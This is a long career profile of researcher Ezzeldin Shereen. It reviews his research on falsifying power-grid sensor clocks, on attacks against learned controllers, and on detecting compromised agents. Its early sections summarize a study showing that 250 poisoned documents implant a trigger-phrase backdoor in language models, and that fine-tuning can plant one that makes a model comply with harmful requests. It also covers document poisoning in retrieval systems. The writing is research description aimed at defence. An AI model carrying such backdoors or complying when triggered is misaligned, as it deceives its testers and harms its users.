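# Ezzeldin Shereen: from power-grid security to AI security at the Alan Turing Institute

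## Education, posts and the sources for his career

Ezzeldin Shereen is a computer security researcher in London at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. He trained as a network engineer in Cairo and earned his doctorate in Stockholm, where he studied attacks on the clocks of the sensors that monitor power grids. He now studies attacks on AI systems.

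Most readers who know his name will have seen it on *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), an October 2025 paper about the text from which large language models (the systems behind chatbots) learn. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed a fixed number of malicious documents into the training text. With 250 such documents, models of every size wrote normally until a chosen phrase appeared in the input, and then produced gibberish, even though the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data, which for a large model means an impractical amount of text.

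Shereen is the sixth of the study's thirteen authors, and is not among its four core contributors or four senior advisors. The study was a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Turing, so it is a poor guide to his own research. The papers on which he is first author are a better guide, and most of them are about electricity.

### Cairo and Stockholm

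Shereen received a B.Sc. in networking engineering from the German University in Cairo in 2014 and an M.Sc. in the same subject a year later, according to his staff profile at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. The profile is headed *Ezzeldin Zaki*, but its biography and his papers use the surname Shereen.

His first publications had nothing to do with security. dblp's *Ezzeldin Shereen*, a list in a public bibliography of computer science, has two conference papers from 2016, both with Tallal Elshabrawy and Mohamed Ashour, on RFID tags, the cheap radio labels that shops and warehouses attach to goods. A reader has to identify many tags over one radio channel, and their replies collide. In the standard remedy, frame slotted ALOHA, the reader announces a frame of $L$ time slots and each of $n$ tags picks a slot at random. A slot is useful only if exactly one tag answers in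 it. The expected share of useful slots is

$$\frac{n}{L}\left(1-\frac{1}{L}\right)^{n-1},$$

which for large numbers of tags peaks at about 37%, when there are as many slots as tags. The "dynamic" version changes $L$ from frame to frame. One of the two papers evaluates the throughput of that version for tags scattered in space. The other deals with errors in decoding the 16-bit random number that a tag sends ahead of its identity, and with what those errors cost in time. This is ordinary performance engineering, and a trace of it survives in the KTH profile, where "performance evaluation of wireless networks" is still among his interests.

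It is less clear when he began his doctorate, since the profile gives only the year he finished. His first paper with György Dán, his supervisor at KTH, dates from 2017, so he was working with Dán's group by then. He defended his thesis, *Security of Time Synchronization for PMU-based Power System State Estimation*, on 29 November 2021. It deals with attackers who falsify the time signals on which grid sensors depend. The opponent, the outside expert who publicly questions the candidate at a Swedish defence, was Joe H. Chow of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York state. The degree is in electrical engineering, from KTH's division of Network and Systems Engineering.

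He then stayed at KTH as a postdoctoral researcher and turned to control programs that learn by trial and error. The profile doesn't show when that post ended, because it is undated and describes him as still a postdoc.

### The web-application paper of 2023

During this period, Shereen collaborated with Pojan Shahrivar and Stuart Millar on *Detecting Web Application DAST Attacks with Machine Learning*, which describes a detector they built for a commercial firewall using a company's private data. Shahrivar and Millar give the security company Rapid7 as their affiliation, while Shereen gives KTH, with a KTH email address. Nothing in the paper suggests that he held a post at Rapid7.

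The connection may have come through the university. Shahrivar wrote a KTH master's thesis on the same problem, *Detection of Vulnerability Scanning Attacks using Machine Learning*, which the Swedish thesis catalogue uppsatser.se dates to 2022. Shereen may have had some part in the thesis, but this is a guess based on the shared university and subject. Rapid7's announcement, *Artificial intelligence and Machine Learning Can Be Used to Stop DAST Attacks* (2023), dates the presentation to 8 November 2023, at a conference in Tampa, and credits only the two Rapid7 authors.

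Dynamic application security testing (DAST) uses a program that sends a stream of requests to a running website to find its weak points. Developers test their own sites this way, and attackers use the same tools to look for a way in. The usual defence is a threshold, such as a maximum number of requests per hour, which is hard to set and produces many false alarms. Shahrivar and colleagues instead used about 94 million suspicious events that the firewall had logged over 48 hours at its three busiest applications. They grouped the events by the internet address they came from, split each address's activity into consecutive time windows, and reduced each window to 469 numbers, including the number of different pages requested. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) then classified each window as scanning or not. They trained it on the first day and tested it on the second, to keep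 a single scan from appearing in both sets.

Windows of 60 seconds worked best. Averaged over the three applications, the detector missed 6% of the attack windows and had an F1 score of 0.94. (F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the alarms are right, and how many of the attacks raise one.)

These scores somewhat overstate how well the detector works. In the test data for the first application, attack windows outnumber the others by about 29 to 1. By the paper's formula, a program that raised the alarm at every window would reach an F1 of 0.98 there, and the trained model reaches 0.97. The third application is a fairer test, with 4,187 attack windows and 3,303 others. The model scores 0.96 on it, compared with about 0.72 for the always-alarm program, so it has clearly learned to distinguish attack windows from the others.

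The labels are also a concern. There were too many windows to label by hand, with millions in the data, so an expert corrected the labels on traffic from a practice website, and the real data was labelled using rules derived from that exercise. The score therefore partly measures agreement with those rules. Rapid7 also described the 6% miss rate as "preventing 94% of DAST attacks". That rate is measured per window, and a long scan fills many windows, so the share of whole attacks that the detector catches could be quite different, and may well be higher.

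### The move to London

The best evidence for when he moved to the Turing is the affiliation under his name on each paper. It is imperfect because authors often list the institution where they did the work, even after they leave, and journals can take a year or more to publish.

The web-application paper lists him at KTH in 2023, as does the preprint of Shereen and Dán's *Network Topology-aware Mitigation of Undetectable PMU Time Synchronization Attacks*. That work continues his doctoral research, and its journal version came out in December 2024. *One Pic is All it Takes* (Shereen, Ristea and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on systems that answer questions from collections of documents, lists him at the Turing. It first came out in April 2025, but the revised version with the Turing affiliation includes download figures up to 16 October 2025, so it does not prove on its own that he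 was there in April. He probably was, since all five of his co-authors also have Turing affiliations.

In August 2025, *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) listed all three authors at KTH, which makes it look as if Shereen had gone back there. The three had published on the same problem in 2023, and the simplest explanation is that Shereen did his share of the work before he left KTH. Two months later, the language-model study again listed him at the Turing.

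He moved to London between 2023 and, in all likelihood, April 2025, but the earliest firm date for him there is October 2025. Papers list institutions but not job titles, so they don't show his exact position at the Turing.

### What he has published

The automatically compiled page *Ezzeldin Shereen* on the index csauthors.net lists 21 items from 2016 to 2025, with between one and three every year. The count includes the thesis and four preprints but excludes any work from 2026. Ten of the items, including the thesis, concern the security of time signals, and four concern reinforcement learning. The language-model study, the paper on document collections and a 2024 review of automated methods for finding software vulnerabilities belong to the latest phase. The other four are the two RFID papers, the web-application paper and a 2019 game-theoretic study of systems that keep checking a user's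 identity throughout a session.

Dán co-authored at least fourteen of the 21 publications. Before moving to London, Shereen did the great majority of his security research with him.

### Ideas that the later work shares

The systems in these papers have little in common, but the method of studying them hardly changes, and a few terms recur.

Each study of an attack starts with a **threat model**, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. In the paper on document collections, the attacker has a sample of the questions users are likely to ask, can add one image to the collection, and wants the system to give wrong or useless answers. Kazari and colleagues consider an attacker who can see what one member of a team of programs sees and can replace that member's actions. A result holds only under its threat model. The web-application detector, for instance, is designed to catch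 an unskilled attacker who runs a scanner on its default settings from a single internet address. It was not tested against someone who spreads the same scan over a thousand addresses.

An **undetectable attack** is one whose effects pass the checks that the defender runs. Suppose a grid operator compares each sensor with its neighbours. One false reading will stand out, but an attacker who can shift several readings by matching amounts may leave the operator with a consistent but wrong picture. In his thesis, Shereen describes the result as "incorrect but credible estimates" of the state of the grid. An attack is only undetectable relative to a particular check, so one that passes the standard test can be easy to catch with a different test. Shereen spends a good part of the thesis looking for such tests.

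Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the target model. In a **white-box attack**, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, and so can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel of an image would alter the model's answer and then make thousands of helpful changes at once. In a **black-box attack**, the attacker lacks this knowledge and has to work indirectly, for example by building the attack against a similar model and hoping that it also works on the target. Shereen and colleagues defend the white-box assumption by pointing out that many good models are free to download and that insiders exist, though in their own experiments some attacks that worked in the white-box setting failed in the black-box one.

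**Reinforcement learning** is training a program by trial and error. At each step $t$ the program, or agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward $R_t$. Training looks for the way of choosing actions that makes the expected total

$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_t\right]$$

as large as possible, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In multi-agent reinforcement learning several agents learn in one shared environment, and in the cooperative kind they all receive the same reward. An attacker can falsify what an agent observes or take over its actions directly. The attacker can also use reinforcement learning as a weapon, by training a program whose goal is to make the team's reward as small as possible. Shereen's work has both uses, with learning systems as targets in some papers and as a means of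 attack in others.

**Data poisoning** means placing malicious items in the data that a model learns from or looks up. Poisoned training data change the model itself. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers using documents fetched from a knowledge base, so an attacker can plant a malicious document there without changing the model.

A **backdoor** is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Poisoned training data can create one. The gibberish in the 2025 study is a deliberately harmless example that is easy to measure during training. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues used fine-tuning, a later stage of training, to plant a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger and the model behaves well without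 it.

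## Doctoral research on false time signals in the power grid, 2017–2024

A phasor measurement unit (PMU) is a sensor that measures the alternating voltage or current at one point in a power grid. It reports the size of the wave and its phase angle, which is how far the wave is through its cycle at an agreed instant. Older grid instruments report about every four seconds and don't share a clock. A PMU sends 50 or 60 timestamped readings a second, so an operator can compare the angles at distant places at the same moment.

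The comparison is only as good as the clocks. On a grid of frequency $f$, a clock error of $\Delta t$ seconds changes the reported angle by

$$\Delta\theta = 360^\circ \times f \times \Delta t.$$

At 50 Hz, a clock error of 1 microsecond (µs) shifts the measured phase angle by 0.018°, and an error of 100 µs shifts it by 1.8°. Even a 1.8° error matters because the power flowing along a line varies roughly with the sine of the angle difference between its ends, which may itself be only a few degrees. If the true difference is 5° and a bad clock makes it look like 6.8°, the operator overestimates the flow by about 36%. In his thesis, Shereen puts the usual requirement for clock accuracy at about 1 µs.

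PMUs get their time from GPS satellites or from a master clock on a network, which sends them messages under the Precision Time Protocol (PTP). An attacker can falsify the time from either source without touching the PMU. Civilian GPS signals carry no authentication, so a receiver can follow counterfeit ones. PTP relies on messages taking equally long in both directions, so a delay in one direction shifts the clock even if every message is genuine. In the thesis, Shereen examines whether such time synchronization attacks can stay hidden, how to detect them, and how to prevent them at a reasonable cost.

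### State estimation and its blind spot

Operators do not rely on raw readings. Software combines them into an estimate of the voltage at every bus, a node where lines, generators and loads meet. With PMUs the relation is linear:

$$z = Hx + e.$$

Here $z$ holds the readings, $x$ the unknown voltages and $e$ the measurement noise, all as complex numbers that carry both size and angle. The matrix $H$ follows from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. There are more readings than unknowns, so the software looks for the voltages that fit best. In the simplest version, least squares, the estimate is

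$$\hat{x} = (H^\dagger H)^{-1}H^\dagger z,$$

where $\dagger$ marks the conjugate transpose. The mismatch that remains, $r = H\hat{x} - z$, is the residual. Bad data detection raises an alarm when the residual is too large to be noise. One common test looks at the largest single entry, scaled by its expected spread, and another at the sum of the squares.

Both tests measure only whether the readings agree with one another. If every clock in the grid ran late by the same amount, all the angles would shift equally, the readings would still agree, and the residual would stay the same size. This would be harmless because power flows depend only on differences between angles. An attack does damage when it shifts a few clocks and the altered readings still agree with the untouched ones.

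A false clock rotates reading $z_i$ by an angle $\alpha_i$. This multiplies the reading by $u_i = e^{j\alpha_i}$, so it changes by $z_i(u_i - 1)$. If the vector of changes equals $Hc$ for some vector $c$, the changes look exactly like a real change in the state of the grid. The estimate moves from $\hat{x}$ to $\hat{x}+c$, and the residual stays the same.

### From two clocks to three

Shereen built on an attack from 2016, when Barreto, Pignati and colleagues showed in *Undetectable Timing-Attack on Linear State-Estimation by Using Rank-1 Approximation* that an attacker could satisfy this condition by changing only the time. Four of the five authors were at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and the fifth was Dán.

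They found that a single false clock almost always shows up in the residual, so an attacker needs at least two. They simulated 21 PMUs on the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard model of a transmission grid. Of the 28 pairs of sensors that measured only current, 10 were vulnerable regardless of the readings. One simulated attack produced errors of more than 500% in estimated quantities. It made the flow on one line look much too high, which could lead an operator to cut off customers needlessly, and the flow on another look too low, which could leave that line overloaded.

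A drawback of this attack is that it needs large clock errors. Its two angles, 1.14 and 0.57 radians, correspond at 50 Hz to errors of about 3.6 and 1.8 milliseconds, thousands of times the usual tolerance. A controller called the clock servo moves a PMU's clock gradually towards its reference. At the rate of 5 µs per second that Barreto and colleagues take as an example, the larger shift would take about 12 minutes, and they left open how an attack could stay hidden during that time.

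A two-clock attack has no hidden route. For a vulnerable set of $p$ clocks, the condition for leaving the residual unchanged reduces to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{p} w_i\,(u_i-1)=0,$$

where the complex numbers $w_i$ depend on the grid and the current readings. One equation in complex numbers amounts to two in real numbers, and the unknowns are the $p$ angles. With two clocks nothing is left free. Apart from "no attack" there is exactly one solution, and clocks that move gradually towards it must pass through settings that break the equation. A third clock leaves one angle free to vary while the other two follow, so there is a continuous range of solutions that includes "no attack".

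This result came out in 2017 as *A continuum of undetectable timing-attacks on PMU-based linear state-estimation*, a conference paper for which the bibliography site researchr lists Shereen as third of six authors. He was then first author of *Feasibility of Time Synchronization Attacks against PMU-based State-Estimation*, a longer study with Delcourt and colleagues that tested whether such attacks would work against a realistic clock. It was also joint work with EPFL, and appeared online in September 2019 and in a 2020 journal volume.

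The study used real PMU data only for variations in electricity demand, which sensors in Lausanne's 125-kilovolt network had recorded. The authors fed these records into the simulated 39-bus grid and did not falsify the clock of any working sensor. They also modelled the servo of PTPd, a widely used open-source program for synchronising clocks over a network.

In the main simulation, the attacker targeted five clocks. The residual stayed suspiciously high for long periods when the attacker ignored the servo, but close to normal when the attacker accounted for it, even though the estimated flow on the target line was wrong by about a factor of ten. A sudden doubling of the load at one of the attacked buses exposed the attack for a while, because the attacker had mispredicted the readings. But many operators' software discards suspicious readings and estimates again. When Shereen and colleagues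 added that step, it removed the warning and left the false flow estimate in place. They therefore advise operators to watch the logs of discarded readings.

The threat model assumes a capable attacker who knows the layout of the grid, sees the PMU readings live and can predict the servo's behaviour. These assumptions are sensible for finding out what needs protection, but they are little help in judging how likely such an attack is. Both teams recommend keeping PMU readings confidential as a simple way to hinder the attacker. According to Barreto and colleagues, the standards of the time required only that the data be authenticated.

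The papers give different minimums for the number of clocks an attacker needs. Barreto and colleagues say at least two, while Shereen and Dán, in their 2024 paper on protecting the network, say that an attack can be undetectable "if and only if" it targets at least three. Taken literally, this conflicts with a lemma in the same paper, under which one attack on two clocks is undetectable. Shereen and Dán mean undetectable in practice, and they cite the feasibility study, where a two-clock attack made the estimated flow drop abruptly and the residual rise. The 2016 paper covered only whether the final false readings would pass the test.

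The 2024 paper proves the earlier work's conjecture that an attack on $p$ vulnerable clocks leaves exactly $p-2$ angles free. The minimum of three clocks therefore depends partly on this result and partly on how clocks behave. If a PMU accepted sudden jumps in time, two clocks might be enough.

### Detecting a false clock

The residual test uses readings from a single instant and no information about the clocks. In *Model-based and Data-driven Detectors for Time Synchronization Attacks against PMUs* (2020), which extends their 2018 conference paper, Shereen and Dán also used the small correction that the clock's servo makes each second. When the time reference is correct, this correction removes a real clock error, and the measured angle responds in a way that they could predict. A false reference makes the corrections push the clock away from the true time, which changes the correlation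 between each correction and the next change in angle. They derived a formula for the normal correlation and raised an alarm when the correlation over the past 200 seconds differed too much from it.

They tested this on synthetic data from two simulated clocks, with 1,000 attacked and 1,000 normal sequences for each scenario. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random attacked sequence above a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. For a shift of 100 µs spread over 200 seconds on the more stable clock, the formula scored 0.94, while a standard method that uses only the clock corrections scored 0.52. This attack is hard to detect because it moves the clock by half a microsecond per second, while the simulated angle readings scatter by the equivalent of about 2 µs from one second to the next. On the less stable clock, the formula and a variant that learns the normal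 correlation from past data both scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

A random forest trained on examples of attacks scored 0.93 on the stable clock, about the same as the formula, so machine learning added little here. The method checks each PMU separately, so an alarm shows which sensor is affected. Most of the evidence comes when the rate of an attack changes, so the method is weakest against an attack at a steady rate, which looks much like a clock with a different natural drift.

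Another defence uses information that operators already collect but discard. Grids carry power in three phases, but most operators reduce these to a single equivalent phase before estimating the grid's state. Delcourt, Shereen and colleagues proved in *Time-Synchronization Attack Detection in Unbalanced Three-Phase Systems* (2021), a joint paper with EPFL, that any attack hidden from a three-phase estimator is also hidden from the single-phase one. When the phases carry unequal loads, the three-phase estimator can detect some attacks that the single-phase one misses, because the false readings must fit three different sets of data at once.

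Delcourt and colleagues simulated 21 PMUs on the 39-bus system, again with demand records from Lausanne. While the phases were nearly balanced, the three-phase estimator gave no advantage. As they raised the load on one phase by 10% to 30%, the attack became steadily easier to detect. With naturally unbalanced records, the three-phase estimator detected an attack on one group of three buses that the single-phase one missed. Neither estimator detected an attack on another group, which falsified a line's flow by a factor of about ten. The defence needs no new sensors, but the researchers expect it to help mainly in local distribution grids, since most transmission grids are close to balanced.

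*Detection and Localization of PMU Time Synchronization Attacks via Graph Signal Processing* (Shereen, Ramakrishna and Dán, 2022) presents a detector that treats the voltages as a signal spread over the network and splits it into patterns, much as a sound splits into low and high notes. Real grid states consist mostly of smooth patterns, in which neighbouring buses have similar values, and false clocks tend to add rough ones.

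The patterns come from the eigenvectors of the grid's admittance matrix, which describes how easily current flows between buses. The $k$ smoothest patterns form a matrix $U_k$, and the state is approximated as $x \approx U_k\tilde{x}_k$, so the estimator has only $k$ unknowns. An attacker must now find a false state that is both consistent and smooth, which leaves fewer options. A smaller $k$ constrains the attacker more but fits genuine data less well. On the 39-bus grid, $k$ was 35, so the extra constraint comes from dropping only four of the 39 patterns.

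They generated 15,000 normal and 15,000 attacked samples, with each attack on three PMUs, and used half for testing. Their best detectors were random forests trained on the new residuals or on the patterns themselves. On the 39-bus grid, with a limit of one false alarm a day, these detected at least 80% of the attacks on highly vulnerable sensors that caused an error above 10 units of power flow. Detectors based on the ordinary residual detected at most 3%. The headline claim of "at least 77% more" attacks detected is the difference between these figures in percentage points.

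The 80% figure is uncertain because the test set was too small to measure it directly. One false alarm a day means one in 4.3 million readings, but the set held only 7,500 normal samples, so Shereen and colleagues fitted a curve to the results at higher false-alarm rates and extended it down to that level. Ten units is also a large error, since the lines falsified in the feasibility study carried less than five. Of the 1,360 test attacks on highly vulnerable sensors, 1,030 were smaller than ten units, and the detectors did much worse on the smallest.

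At a 5% false-alarm rate, the authors' methods identified at least 79% of the PMUs under attack in the same class of large attacks, compared with at most 9% for the older methods. Detection also worked in simulations of grids with 118, 300 and 2,383 buses, the last a model of the Polish grid. Identifying which PMUs were under attack already worked less well at 118 buses, and the authors reported no results on this for the two larger grids.

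### Authenticating network time

PTP version 2.1, standardized as IEEE 1588-2019, lets devices authenticate time messages, so that a clock can reject forged ones. In a 2019 conference paper, *Next steps in security for time synchronization*, Shereen, Dán and three co-authors used an experimental testbed to check whether the extra processing makes clocks less accurate. According to the thesis, authentication had no significant effect on clock accuracy or network delay. These tests are the main hardware result in a body of work that otherwise consists of proofs and simulations.

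The remaining problem is the cost of upgrading equipment and managing cryptographic keys. A PMU gets authenticated time only if every device between it and the master clock supports authentication. In *Network-aware Mitigation of Undetectable PMU Time Synchronization Attacks*, Shereen and Dán (2020) proposed upgrading only the parts of the network that serve vulnerable PMUs. They showed that finding the cheapest set of upgrades is NP-hard (no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time) and gave an approximate method.

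The 2024 paper uses a weaker definition of protection. If an authenticated path joins two clocks, forged messages can only shift them together, so they count as one. An operator can therefore leave some clocks exposed, as long as no vulnerable group contains more than two that can be shifted independently. This means that for every three clocks in such a group, an authenticated path must join two of them or join one to the master clock. The problem is still NP-hard. The simpler of the paper's two approximation algorithms goes through these sets of three and takes the shortest suitable path for each.

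It guarantees only that the cost is at most $K$ times the optimum, where $K$ is the number of sets of three. This guarantee is weak, since a single group of six vulnerable clocks already has 20 such sets. In simulations, the savings were much larger than this bound suggests. Compared with upgrading every PMU, the two approximations cut the number of upgraded devices by at least 87% on a 118-bus grid, 95% on a 145-bus grid and 76% on a 300-bus grid. Compared with the 2020 method, the savings were at least 40%, 53% and 30%.

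Those savings depend on the shape of the communication network, which Shereen and Dán had to invent. They built it from a random selection of the grid's connections, which puts vulnerable clocks close together and keeps the paths between them short. On randomly generated networks, where vulnerable clocks could be anywhere, the 2020 method did slightly better. An operator whose data cables do not follow the power lines might save less.

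The scheme also cannot stop an attacker who delays genuine messages, a limit stated in the paper. It leaves up to two independent clocks in a group exposed, so it relies on bad data detection to catch an attack on that pair. The evidence that detection would catch such an attack is the simulated two-clock attack in the feasibility study, which assumed one particular clock servo.

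## Attacks on learning controllers and how to detect them, 2019–2025

Shereen could work out attacks on PMU clocks largely with algebra, because state estimation is linear and the condition for staying hidden is an equation. Controllers are harder to analyse because their response to each reading changes the grid, which affects the next reading, so an attacker has to plan a sequence of false data. Between 2023 and 2025 Shereen, György Dán and Kiarash Kazari, a researcher in the same division at KTH, published four papers on such problems. They trained programs to find attacks, attacked controllers that had learned by trial and error, and used neural networks to recognise a compromised controller by its behaviour.

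Shereen had already co-written *Adversarial Attacks on Continuous Authentication Security* (2019), with S. Saritas as first author, according to KTH's *Publications by György Dán*. The paper models repeated identity checks as a dynamic game, in which an attacker and a defender make choices over time and each plans for the other's. Solving such a game analytically usually requires a simple model of both sides. When the system is too complicated for that, reinforcement learning can search for a good strategy in a simulator.

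### Learning to attack frequency control

A power grid holds its frequency, 50 or 60 Hz, only while generation matches consumption. If consumption runs ahead, the generators slow down and the frequency drops. Automatic generation control (AGC) is the loop that corrects this. Every few seconds it computes an area control error for each region of the grid, which in simplified form is

$$\mathrm{ACE} = \Delta P + B\,\Delta f.$$

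Here $\Delta P$ is how much more power the region exports than planned, $\Delta f$ is the deviation from the nominal frequency, and $B$ is a positive constant that converts frequency into power. When the error is negative, the region is generating too little, so AGC signals its generators to produce more.

The AGC loop acts on its sensor readings as if they were correct. Suppose the true frequency is 50 Hz and an attacker makes the sensors report 50.1 Hz. AGC cuts generation to correct a surplus that does not exist, and the true frequency falls. Tan, Nguyen and colleagues point out in *Optimal False Data Injection Attack against Automatic Generation Control in Power Grids* that such an excursion can trigger emergency measures that disconnect customers or generators.

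To stay hidden, the attacker has to keep the readings plausible while the grid reacts to them. Shereen, Kazari and Dán (2024), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Undetectable Attacks Against Automatic Generation Control*, gave this task to a reinforcement-learning agent that sees only part of the state of the grid. The agent has two objectives, to do damage and to avoid detection, and a flexible reward function sets the balance between them. The simplest reward of this type is

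$$r_t = \text{damage}_t - \lambda \times \text{suspicion}_t,$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of looking suspicious. With $\lambda=0$ the agent attacks as hard as it can and pays no attention to alarms. With a very large $\lambda$ it learns to do almost nothing. Training agents at several values in between shows how much damage an attacker must give up to stay hidden, and a defender can use that to compare detectors.

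This approach is less conclusive than the PMU work. A successful agent proves that an attack exists, but an agent may fail just because it was badly trained.

### Learned voltage control in a microgrid

A microgrid is a small power grid that has its own generators and can run while disconnected from the main grid. Its solar panels and batteries supply direct current, which inverters turn into alternating current. Each inverter has a fast local control that lets its voltage and frequency fall slightly as the load grows, and a slower "secondary" control brings them back to their nominal values. Engineers usually design the secondary control from a mathematical model of the microgrid, but the model is often inaccurate, so some researchers want to use learning agents for secondary control instead.

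In *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Secondary Control* (2023), Shereen, Kazari and Dán describe their work as the first study of how well such agents withstand false data. They simulated a microgrid with four generators and two loads, and made each generator an agent. Each agent observes its own voltage and frequency at the current and previous time steps, and sets the target voltage for its inverter. It receives a positive reward while the voltage stays within 5% of nominal, a small penalty beyond that, and a penalty of 20 once the voltage is more than 20% off. The agents control only voltage, and a model-based controller handles frequency in every experiment.

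The attacker can shift each voltage reading by up to 10% of the nominal value and each frequency reading by up to 1%. The threat model also favors the attacker by assuming it knows the microgrid's layout and the electrical properties of its parts. Shereen and colleagues trained the attacker, like the controllers, by reinforcement learning. Its reward is the negative of the controllers' combined reward. This reward doesn't account for stealth, so the experiment measures only damage.

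The learned controllers withstood attacks much better than the standard model-based design. When each controller faced an attack trained against it, the largest voltage deviation averaged 16.6% with the standard design, 6.8% with one learned design, and 4.8% with the other, which was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Random false readings did more damage to the standard design than trained attacks did to the learned ones. In almost all the scenarios, access to two of the four generators was enough for nearly the full effect.

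An attack trained on the standard model-based controller did more harm to the PPO controller (6.6%) than the attack trained on the PPO controller itself, so the purpose-built attack was not the worst possible. Shereen and colleagues attribute this to the learned controllers' more random output, which makes it harder for an attacking agent to learn what works. If they are right, the measured resilience comes partly from the difficulty of training the attack, and a more capable attacker could narrow the gap. The ranking seems more reliable, because every trained attack they tried hurt the learned controllers less than the model-based ones. Keeping the controller's design secret would give an operator little protection, because attacks trained on one controller worked well on others.

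The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the model-based side. Shereen and colleagues included a hardened version that ignores neighbours whose readings are too high or too low, and it strayed by 13.3%. But that method needs a more densely connected communication network than their microgrid had, so each generator ended up using only its own readings. The study covers a single simulated microgrid in episodes of 1.2 seconds, and does not address learned frequency control. In *Securing Cyber-Physical LFC Systems*, Dini, Sheshyekani and Dagdougui (2026) examined how small errors in the agents' observations affect learned frequency control in AGC, and proposed retraining the agents as a defence.

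### Teammates that watch each other

Two papers deal with identifying which part of a system is under attack, which making a controller more resilient does not do. Kazari is the first author on both and Shereen the second. Neither paper lists who did what, but Kazari published a further detection paper with Dán in 2025 without Shereen, so this line of work is probably best seen as Kazari's.

*Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) is about attacks on a team of agents that have learned to cooperate. The attacker takes over the actions of one agent, the victim, to ruin the team's performance. In the paper, the teammates watch each other, because the victim can't be relied on to report the attack and a central monitor would have to collect data from every agent.

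They first trained the team and froze its behaviour. The team then played 20,000 normal episodes, during which each agent trained a recurrent neural network, a type of network that keeps a memory of earlier inputs, to predict what each teammate would do next. The network uses only what the watching agent can see, and gives a probability $p_t(a)$ for every action $a$ open to the teammate. When the teammate takes action $a_t$, the watcher computes

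$$z_t = \log\frac{p_t(a_t)}{\max_a p_t(a)}.$$

This is zero if the teammate takes the action the network rated most likely, and negative otherwise. If the network gave the most likely action 60% and the teammate chose one with 6%, $z_t$ is about −2.3. If the probabilities were more evenly spread, with 22% for the most likely action and 18% for the chosen one, $z_t$ is only about −0.2. Dividing by the maximum keeps a teammate from scoring low just because it is hard to predict. The normality score is the average of $z_t$ over a recent window or over the whole episode so far, and the watcher flags the teammate when the score falls below a threshold. In the tests, an alarm from any one watcher counted as a detection.

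Kazari and colleagues tested the scheme in four simulated games. Two were battles in the video game StarCraft II, with teams of five and ten units. The third was Tag, in which three agents chase a prey, and the fourth had five agents collecting food on a small grid. The researchers scored the scheme on the same scale as Shereen's clock detectors, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Against an attacker who controls the victim's actions and aims only to cause damage, it scored 1 in both battles and 0.98 in the other two games. Against one who falsifies what the victim observes, it scored 0.999 in the battles, 0.96 in Tag and 0.87 in the food game.

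Detection was also fast in the larger battle, taking fewer than ten steps on average in episodes of up to 150, with almost no false alarms. It took relatively longer in Tag, where an agent has only five possible actions, all about equally likely at the start.

### An attacker who knows the detector

Those attackers did not try to hide, so Kazari and colleagues designed an attack on their own scheme in which the adversary knows the prediction networks and the thresholds. The adversary tries to minimize the team's reward while keeping its expected score above the threshold for every watcher at every step. The exact problem is intractable because the score depends on the whole history. They replaced the constraint with a looser one on the discounted sum of the $z_t$ values, and proved that the best attack under it is at least as damaging as the best under the original. If a defender could solve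 the looser problem exactly, the solution would give an upper bound on the harm from attacks that stay hidden in this sense.

To look for that attack, they trained an agent on the reward

$$-R_t + \sum_i \lambda_i z_t^{i},$$

where $R_t$ is the team's reward and $z_t^i$ is the value that watcher $i$ computes. This is the same bargain between damage and suspicion as in the AGC attack. The guarantee weakens in practice because a trained agent may miss the optimum. The constraint also concerns the average score, so an attack that meets it can still set off an alarm in a particular episode.

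In the battles and in Tag, the attacker could hide only by behaving much like the real agent, which let the team do its job. In the food game, it did as much damage as an attacker that ignored the detector, yet the scheme caught it only about 20% of the time. Kazari and colleagues suggest that the agents' observations may have too little in common for them to predict each other, or that the task may need such exact coordination that a small deviation ruins it.

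Both conditions could easily hold outside games. Each generator in the microgrid study measures only its own voltage and frequency, and its neighbours may not be able to predict its actions from their own readings. None of the detection experiments uses a power grid, so this is untested.

### Continuous actions

The 2023 scheme needs a finite list of actions, but a motor or an inverter takes a setting from a continuous range. One could cut the range into steps, but the number of combinations grows exponentially. With three levels for each of five dimensions, the network must output 243 probabilities, and with nine dimensions almost 20,000. The August 2025 paper by Kazari and colleagues, which they presented at a European AI conference that October, avoids this by predicting a multivariate Gaussian, the bell curve in several dimensions. The network then outputs only a mean $\mu$ and a covariance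 matrix $\Sigma$, which take 20 numbers for five dimensions and 54 for nine. The score becomes

$$z_t = -\tfrac12 (a_t-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a_t-\mu),$$

so it falls as the action moves away from the prediction, measured against how uncertain the prediction is.

If the prediction is right, this score has a mean of $-d/2$ and a variance of $d/2$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. These values stay fixed even though the prediction changes at every step. Detecting an attack therefore reduces to noticing that an average has shifted, for which statisticians have a standard tool, the cumulative sum or CUSUM test:

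$$c_t = \max\left(0,\; c_{t-1} + \frac{-d/2 - z_t}{\sqrt{d/2}} - b\right).$$

The allowance $b$ pulls the sum back towards zero in normal operation. A lasting drop in the score makes the sum rise until it crosses a threshold. A second sum, working in the opposite direction, detects an agent that follows the predictions more closely than a normal agent would.

To check the Gaussian assumption, Kazari and colleagues compared the average score of normal agents with $-d/2$ and found agreement within 2% in all four of their simulations. This is a weaker test of the assumption than it seems, because any distribution with the predicted mean and covariance, Gaussian or not, gives the same average. It does show that the average is stable, which the CUSUM test needs.

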